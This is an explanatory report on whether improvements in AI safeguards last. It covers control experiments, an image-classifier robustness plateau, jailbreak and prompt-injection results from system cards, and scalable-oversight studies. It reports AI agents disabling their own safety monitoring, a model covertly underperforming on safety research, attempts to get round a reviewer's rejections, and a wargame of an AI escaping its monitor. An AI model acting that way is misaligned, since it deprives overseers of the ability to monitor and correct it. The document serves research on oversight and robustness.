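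Catching each additional harmful action also requires more needless reviews than the one before. The first 9 take about 11 needless reviews each. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% takes about 300 for each additional harmful action caught, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 1,900.

The better monitor raises fewer false alarms, but harmless actions still outnumber harmful ones by a thousand to one. As a result, even if it catches 99% of the 10 harmful actions at a 1% false-alarm rate, about 91% of its alarms are false.

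Control experiments can make the reviewers' job look easier than it would be in practice. With 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless actions, the original monitor would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Reviewers who find harm in nearly every alarm will probably stay alert. If attacks were much rarer and only one alarm in a hundred was correct, reviewers might start approving actions by habit, and a 99% score that assumes perfect reviewers would then be too high.

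### Image classifiers since 2018

Control experiments are too new to show how plateaus develop over many years. Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, have a much longer public record. A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, horses and trucks. The attacker tries to make the program choose the wrong class and may change every pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the program still classifies correctly after the attack, much like a safety score. A classifier with no defences scores 0%.

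Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model to correct scores inflated by error-prone testing. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models with methods adapted to each model, and the leaderboard shows its lowest known score.

The table shows the best new model of each year. The figures up to 2023 come from a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports the same top two scores for June 2021.

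| Year | Robust accuracy of best new model | Rise in the record, in points | Cut in remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 | 28% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 | 16% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 0.7 | 2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | none | none |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 4.5 | 13% |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 4.2 | 15% |
| 2025 to July 2026 | no new entry | none | none |

Gains slowed both in points and as a share of remaining failures. The record rose by 21.8 points in the two years to 2020 and by 9.4 points in the next four. Remaining failures fell by 39% in the first period and by 28% in the second.

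The slowdown was uneven, though. The record rose by less than a point over 2021 and 2022, which could reasonably have been called a plateau, and then by 8.7 points over the next two years. The record model of 2023 used 50 million computer-generated training images, and one of the two record models of 2024 used 300 million.

The most recent record dates from June 2024, when *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. It still stood two years later, when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined every defended model on the leaderboard and found none newer than 2024. He also calculated how much the defences reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The record model classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. The average shortfall across all 98 defended models in this category is 12 points. The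 shortfall has narrowed for the top models, since the best model of 2018 classified only 87.1% of unaltered images correctly.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a score of 76.63%, which isn't comparable with the leaderboard figures even though it looks like a new record. The model includes some randomness, so it needs a different version of the test. The earlier method they compare it with scored 71.29% on that version. Habibi and colleagues say the leaderboard figures are only context for their own.

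A defence's score can depend a lot on which attacks are used to test it. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% on the standard attacks, which would have been the record until 2024. Attacks developed against the model it was built on later reduced its score to 64.20%, lower than that model's own score. Four other published defences in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard scored less than 2%.

### An estimated limit near 90%

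Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far the existing training method could go with more computing power. They trained classifiers of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, one of these reduces to

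L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the model's error on a measure that combines altered and unaltered images, N is the size of the model and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. In terms of robust accuracy, the predicted limit is about 90%.

The formulas helped Bartoldson and colleagues choose better combinations of model size and data, and raise the record from 71.07% to 73.71%. But the formulas also predict that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their record model needed. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

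An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, and it assumes that the training method stays the same. Amini and colleagues gained their 1.6 points two months later by modifying finished models, with almost no extra computation.

To find out why accuracy might have a limit below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to classify them. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some of these images no longer showed any clear object, and 39% appeared to show an object from a different class. Assuming people get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the full test is 90.46%, very close to the limit the formula predicts.

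The 90% figure comes from a small sample of three people on the same research team. The attacks were also aimed at the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed to fool them. Still, the label problem seems real, and it may grow as defences improve, because earlier work cited in the study found that attacks on well-defended classifiers fool people more easily than attacks on undefended ones.

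### Which causes explain the image record?

The size of the test set explains little of the leveling off. With 10,000 images, the standard error of a score is less than half a point. An error of that size casts doubt on the 0.7-point gain of 2021, but it couldn't hide a gain of several points. Review capacity isn't a cause either, because there are no reviewers.

Label errors explain part of the gap. The 727 doubtful images make up 7% of the test and 28% of the failures of the model Bartoldson and colleagues studied. Without them, its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 failures are images that people could usually still recognise. Bad labels may therefore explain a limit near 90%, but not why the record stopped at 75%.

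A weak red team would make the scores too high, and there is good evidence that attacks on image classifiers have often been weak. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that adaptive attacks had beaten more than 50 published defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that tests of attacks are often flawed, and offers a public ranking of attacks to help researchers choose strong ones.

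Even good attacks miss a lot. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change only a few pixels, a new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an established set of attacks did not, and the established set succeeded in 263 cases where the new attack did not. Comparing two red teams this way is also a useful check in control experiments. If each team finds many failures that the other missed, there are probably more to find. Heavy overlap is less informative, because both teams may be missing the same failures.

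Results may have been flat since 2024 simply because fewer people are trying to build better defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe research shifting from image classifiers to language models. Without new entries, the leaderboard can't show whether better defences are possible.

### What carries over to control experiments

The figures of 75% and 90% do not apply to control experiments. An image classifier has to answer every time, while control safeguards can hold back a suspicious action for review. Failed attempts also have consequences for an untrusted model, but not for the classifier's attacker. The 90% limit exists partly because image attacks can change what a picture shows while staying within the permitted number of steps. A control experiment would have the same problem only if its definition of harm were open to dispute.

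The causes of plateaus also apply to language models, and a red team running out of ideas may be a bigger problem for them than for image classifiers. Rando and colleagues explain that an image attack has a strict size limit and a clear measure of success, so a program can search for the strongest one. An attack on a language model can be almost any text, and as of their early 2025 paper, people were still finding stronger attacks than programs could. Control experiments often have a clear measure of success, because a program can check whether a particular harmful action happened, but the range of possible attacks is just as wide. When attacks stop improving, the red team may have searched only a small part of that range.

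Rando and colleagues also consider the argument that language models have an easier task than image classifiers in one respect, because a safeguard may only need to block certain outputs in every context, while a classifier must recognise a cat whenever there is one. They reply that the same harmful content can take many forms and a request for it can be split into harmless-looking parts. In their view, newer models had become harder to attack on average but had barely improved in the worst case.

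Outside attackers exposed many of the weak image defences, and language models may get less of that scrutiny. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicted in 2025 that few researchers would have the money or incentive to test other people's defences, because large models were expensive to run and attacks on them were inefficient. AI attackers have since made outside tests cheaper, but a blue team that wants to know whether its plateau is real may still have to pay for a new red team itself.

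## What do the records of released AI systems show?

Once a company releases an AI system, government testers, security firms and ordinary users look for ways past its safeguards, whether or not the company pays them. Developers also publish their own test results with each new model, in a document called a system card. Together, the outsiders' findings and the system cards show how the safeguards of real products have changed from one model to the next.

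Most records of released AI systems concern misuse by people. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model help with something its developer forbids, such as making a weapon. Prompt injections also come from people rather than from the model. Much of the defence against both is training the model to refuse, and a control experiment can't rely on that training. If a new model resists jailbreaks better only because it refuses more reliably, misuse has become harder, but control may not have improved. Gains from separate monitors could carry over to control more easily, although a monitor built to spot questions about weapons won't necessarily notice a sabotaged computer program.

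### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works across a range of harmful requests) in every system whose safeguards they have tested. The time needed to find one has changed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

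A success rate would not have shown this change. Both attacks worked about equally well once found, so the two systems would have had similarly poor worst-case safety scores. Time to success measures how long the attacker took to find a working attack, so it remains informative even when every system eventually fails. When no attack succeeds, it gives a lower limit, such as "more than 40 hours", instead of a perfect score.

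But the result depends heavily on who the attackers are and what they already know. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else had spent discovering the weakness, so part of the increase comes from the difference between reusing a known attack and inventing a new one.

A single pair of times is also weak evidence about the size of the change, because luck affects how long a search takes. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, a measured 42-fold increase (from 10 minutes to 420) has a 95% interval of about 1.1-fold to 1,600-fold. The second system was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain. Real search times may vary less than this, since an expert who knows a public attack will probably find it quickly every time.

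Even two exact times would not establish a trend. AISI chose this pair as an example of progress and does not name the systems, so the difference could reflect different priorities at two companies as much as six months of research. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures. A UK government press release nevertheless presented the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

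Later tests have not extended the rise. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news article *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for that model in every round of testing, often within hours. These results don't show that safeguards have become weaker since 2025, because they concern hacking rather than biology and AISI's testers could see more of GPT-5.6's safeguards than a real attacker could.

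According to the same system card, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% result is for an attack that OpenAI had already studied. OpenAI also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

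### Differences between developers and requests

Safeguards have improved unevenly. In its latest tests for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while other systems took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The same system could also be much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology, partly because some monitors cover only one type of misuse and partly because requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block without hindering ordinary users. Progress was most limited for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair copies it doesn't host.

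In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured the gap between developers in monetary terms. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using only publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

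| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower limits because the search ended without a success. AISI had already found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, so FAR.AI's zero shows only that the model withstood a basic set of attacks. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

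Someone stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model, so for some kinds of misuse the capable system with the weakest safeguards matters most. An untrusted model inside a company can't choose which safeguards it faces, unless it can move its work to a part of the company where they are weaker.

Different tests can also lead to very different conclusions about the same model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. It also answered 99% of the safe prompts, so its safeguards were unusually permissive rather than poor in every respect. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, the same model gave a safe response 94.3% of the time. The two tests used different prompts, and neither result is wrong.

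People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published the first version of a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks. This version covers safeguards against hacking.

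### Are more capable models harder to attack?

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their robustness to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation has a size of about 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

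With few models, a correlation of that size is hard to distinguish from either zero or a fairly strong correlation. With 20 models, for example, the 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.66. The comparison also mixes companies that put different amounts of work into safeguards, which could hide a relationship within any one company's models.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing them. If so, a rise in safety from one model to the next is better evidence of the developer's recent work than of how the following model will behave.

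### Attack success from 2024 to 2026

According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded within 10 attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high. Developers reported these figures themselves, and the tests took place shortly after each model's release, before attackers had had much time to adapt to it.

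OpenAI's system cards allow a more detailed comparison. The GPT-5.6 card gives results for several generations of models on two tests of resistance to known prompt injections and on a test of biology requests. The first injection test plants attacks in material from connected services, and the second uses stronger attacks on web search and other tools.

| Model | Injections resisted, connected services | Injections resisted, search and other tools | Severe biology requests handled safely | Harmless biology requests answered |
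|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 98.9% |

Resistance to known injections improved with every generation until the first test could no longer show improvement. The biology results are more mixed. GPT-5.4 had the best safety score but refused almost a third of the harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1% of them, but it responded unsafely to 5.7% of severe requests, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.4. It did better than GPT-5.2 on both measures.

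Two months later OpenAI stopped using both injection tests because recent models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a harder test, made up of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions earlier that year. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a 69% reduction.

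The improvement was much larger in OpenAI's internal test, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. That test uses an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI uses to train its models. If we treat the 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test as independent, the success rate per attempt there fell only about 3.5-fold. The two tests use different scenarios, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is also what we would expect if Astra had learned to resist its training opponent better than it resists other attackers. OpenAI does use unfamiliar attackers in other tests. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker it kept out of training, and Astra also outperformed earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that could adapt over several turns.

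Comparisons across companies' system cards are less reliable. The 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than the 20.0% in the comparison with Claude Opus 5, although both were measured on Gray Swan benchmarks with 15 attempts allowed. The attack sets or settings presumably differed.

Anthropic's models also improved on some measures but not others. Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate then seen on a Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic describes its overall resistance to malicious attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors. Anthropic reports that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In coding tasks related to hacking, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

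A new release also doesn't always improve on the previous one. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests of adaptive jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra did better, but GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well in some tests, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests, according to the system card that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Many of these tests leave out the monitors and filters used in the finished product. For example, OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model alone to check that the model's training works without those safeguards. This makes sense for misuse, where each layer of protection should be as strong as possible. But it means that the best-documented gains come largely from the model's tendency to refuse, the one layer that a control experiment assumes may have failed.

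### When the model itself weakens the safeguards

System cards have begun to include tests of whether models respect limits when no attacker is present. In one test, OpenAI measured how often models tried to get round a reviewing program's rejection of an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried 5% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on it. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not prove Astra would respect every restriction in other settings.

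In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents, one of them based on Astra, had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). Astra's perfect score had covered a different kind of situation from the one that arose in this work. Safety scores from control experiments have a similar limit if the experimenters keep every safeguard running. Suppose a set of safeguards stops 96% of attacks when it is on and none when it is off. The real score is about 91% if the set is off during 5% of attacks, and zero if a model switches it off before every attack. An experiment can measure this risk only if its rules let the untrusted model try to interfere with the safeguards.

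The following month OpenAI reported that Astra had covertly done worse work on safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed this, as Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Control experiments are safety research too, so a model playing the attacker may also hold back, which would inflate the safety score whether the model is scheming or merely uneasy about the task. Experimenters can guard against this by also using human attackers or a model from another developer. Otherwise, they can't safely assume they would notice the problem. OpenAI wrote in the Astra system card, which Transformer quotes, that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly.

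Missed misbehaviour also affects scores that count how often a model misbehaves. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if two models each misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the automated labelling caught 80 cases for the first but only 40 for the second, the second would appear to misbehave half as often. Astra did better than its predecessor on many other tests, so much of its improvement is probably real. To measure how much, OpenAI would need people to check a random sample of each model's unflagged tasks.

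## Do gains last when the model being overseen becomes more capable?

AI companies often replace their models within months, so safeguards tested on one model may soon have to contain a stronger one. If the new model is better at attacking, the old safety score will be too high. But developers can also use stronger models as monitors, so whether a gain lasts depends on whether extra capability improves attacks more than it improves monitoring.

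*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 14 language models and four games. Scalable oversight here means the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or stop an attacker, and the models played both roles.

### Two ratings for every model

Each model has one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an attacker. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the attacker's is E_A, the overseer's chance of winning is

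p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 91% when the overseer is rated 400 points higher.

The formula also works in reverse, turning a safety score into a difference in ratings. At a score of 50%, the two sides are level. At 96%, the safeguards win 24 times for every loss, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(24), or about 552 points. Suppose new safeguards raise the score from 50% to 96%, and the developer then replaces the untrusted model with stronger attackers:

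| Rise in the attacker's rating | Score with old safeguards | Score with new safeguards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| 200 | 24% | 88% | 64 |
| 400 | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| 800 | 1% | 19% | 18 |

The new safeguards are better than the old ones by 552 rating points in every row, but in the last row they stop only about a fifth of attacks. An improvement over the old safeguards can therefore last even as protection weakens. The gain in percentage points is also a poor guide to protection, since it rises before it falls.

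This calculation assumes that one number describes how strong each side is, as in the transitive games described earlier. The new safeguards could do worse than the old ones if a stronger attacker finds a weakness that only the new ones have.

### A curve with two flat parts

Engels and colleagues compared each model's ratings in the games with its general capability. For the latter they used its rating in the public Chatbot Arena ranking. They propose that skill at any particular game follows a curve with three parts:

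- E = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Here g is general capability, E is the player's rating in the game, and α is the number of rating points gained for each point of general capability. Below g₁, a player is too weak for extra capability to matter, as with a toddler playing chess. Above g₂, a player has nothing left to learn, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw against each other.

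They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. When models wrote programs to play the game, their ratings were flat, then rose, then flattened again once the programs used the best strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well.

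The flat parts suggest further explanations for a plateau in safety scores. If attackers are still below g₁, several generations of models may all score close to 100% for safety because none can carry out the attack. The score could then start to fall once models pass g₁, even if the safeguards stay the same. If attackers are above g₂, more capable models are no more dangerous in that task, so a gain for the defence should last.

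On the lower flat part of the curve, a somewhat better monitor may not help, though a much better one would. On the upper flat part, better monitors no longer help, so the safety score will fall if attackers are still improving. The score can also stay level while monitors and attackers improve at the same rate.

### Four games, four patterns

Mafia is a party game in which five villagers, the overseers, try to identify one hidden killer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the overseer judges who is right. In the code game, the attacker hides a flaw in a program and the overseer checks the program. In the wargame, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

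| Game | Attackers' gain from general capability | Overseers' gain from general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | None | Clear |
| Mafia | Clear | Larger than the attackers' |
| Code | Large | Small |
| Wargame | Almost none | Clear |

The code game gives the most reason to doubt that gains last, though its attackers were weak to begin with. Even the strongest barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. Attackers often failed because their altered programs did not meet the game's requirements. More capable models succeeded more often mainly because more of their programs met them. Among programs that met the requirements, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape detection.

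An ordinary safety score doesn't distinguish attacks that the monitor catches from attacks that don't work. Suppose half of a red team's attacks work, and a monitor catches 80% of those. The safety score is 90%. If a more capable attacker makes every attack work, the score drops to 80%, even though the monitor still catches the same share of working attacks. Once every attack works, attackers can't gain any more this way, so their curve should flatten unless they also get better at hiding flaws.

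The debate result looks more encouraging, and the judges' improvement is more informative than the attackers' ratings. Engels and colleagues expected those ratings to stay flat because the debaters argue against each other. Better debaters can strengthen the case for the right answer as well as the wrong one. The judges improved on three of the four question sets, each with 20 questions. On the fourth, neither side gained much.

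### Oversight in steps

When an overseer can't handle a much stronger model directly, overseeing in several steps might work better. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose an overseer leads an equally capable attacker by 300 rating points, and each point of general capability adds one rating point to either side. If the target is 400 general points stronger than the first overseer, direct oversight works 36% of the time. If oversight is split into two steps of 200 points, each step works 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With three steps, the total falls to 38%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the attacker has the advantage at equal capability, a single step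 is best.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to find the best number of steps for each game. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the wargame. Debate's rate is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while players who act at random almost never win the other games.

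The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. They also assume that none of the lines flattens.

### Two moving curves

A gain measured with one pair of models doesn't show how quickly attackers and overseers each improve as general capability rises. Suppose a set of safeguards scores 96%, and the developer then upgrades both the untrusted model and the monitor by 200 points of general capability. If each of those points adds 1.5 rating points for attackers and 0.5 for overseers, the safeguards' lead shrinks by 200 rating points. Their score drops to 88%, and successful attacks nearly triple, from 4% to 12%. If overseers gain 1.5 and attackers 0.5 instead, the score rises to almost 99%.

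With the first pair of values, upgrading only the untrusted model would reduce the score to 81%. Such a one-sided upgrade could easily happen, because a developer that doesn't trust its newest model may not want to use it as a monitor. To estimate the slopes, experimenters need results from several attackers and several overseers of different strengths, not just many attacks tested with one attacker and one overseer.

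The slopes in the 2025 study probably don't apply directly to current safeguards. Its strongest model was an early-2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, far weaker than today's leading models. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and an AI that escapes in a story might not be able to do so in reality. The attackers were instructed to misbehave but had no special training for it. One model refused so often that the researchers left it out of the wargame. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps of oversight, and errors in one step could make the next more likely to fail. They suggest applying their method to more realistic settings, including AI control experiments.

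### Measurements from 2026

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a preliminary study with a small set of tasks, also found that more capable monitors caught more misbehaviour and that more capable agents evaded the monitors more often.

More capable models don't always do better, however. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models tried to spot a mismatch that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. They fell short of the best possible score by 39.1 percentage points on average. A model's shortfall had no detectable link to its capability, though a sample of nine could reveal only a very strong link. Telling the models what procedure to follow reduced the average shortfall to 16.2 points. AISI had also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness to attack.

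Researchers have also tested debate with different pairs of models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer was correct. They compared its performance with only the stronger model's defence of the answer to its performance with a critic's argument as well. The gains below are in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

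| Stronger model and judge | Tasks the stronger model solves alone | Tasks the judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
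| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in ability, yet one gained 14.0 points and the other 1.4, which could be chance. With a simpler version of the instructions, the 14.0-point gain was only 7.3. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. They treat this as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. If it holds, a gain could disappear as the judge becomes more capable and catches up with the critic.

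A change can also help a weak overseer and hurt a stronger one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that replacing debate with a cooperative format improved results by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. This comparison used only one pair of models to advise the judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from an AI judge, extra turns of debate helped more when the judge was weaker. Three turns with a weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as two turns with the standard judge.

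Human overseers pose a different problem because developers can't replace them with a more capable version every few months. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and AI models judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is a real improvement but not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

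AI judges started with much higher accuracy and had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. All the debates used the same debating model, so the study can't show whether people would still benefit if the debaters were more capable.

### The UK AI Security Institute's assessment

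On 21 May 2026, UK AISI published an assessment of whether overseeing AI systems will become harder. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on published research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It defines oversight as checking models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, so its question is broader than whether one monitor can catch a stronger model.

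Existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report. But they depend on features that future systems may not have, and newer methods are not yet ready to replace them. For example, current models do much of their reasoning in text that a monitor can read. If developers switched to models that reasoned entirely in hidden internal states, monitors would lose that information. In the 2025 study's terms, the overseers' whole curve would drop, however capable the monitors were.

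The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Some are already visible, such as models recognising tests and changing their behaviour. Taylor explains that a rating of "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings are expert judgements and don't cover systems far more capable than people.

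Taylor personally thinks that present oversight is fairly good and that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, but OpenAI later found that its monitors mostly missed Astra's covert underperformance. Taylor expects rising capability to be the main problem for oversight, although he thinks some of the more specific risks are easier to prevent.

The report recommends that developers state which features their safety claims depend on, measure those features regularly and forecast whether they will last. Otherwise, a safety argument could become invalid without anyone noticing. Many of these features are not routinely measured now.

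The experts disagreed about how far developers can rely on control, including whether monitoring what a model does and using safeguards such as blocking suspicious actions will be enough to prevent harm. If these measures aren't enough, developers will need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is aligned.
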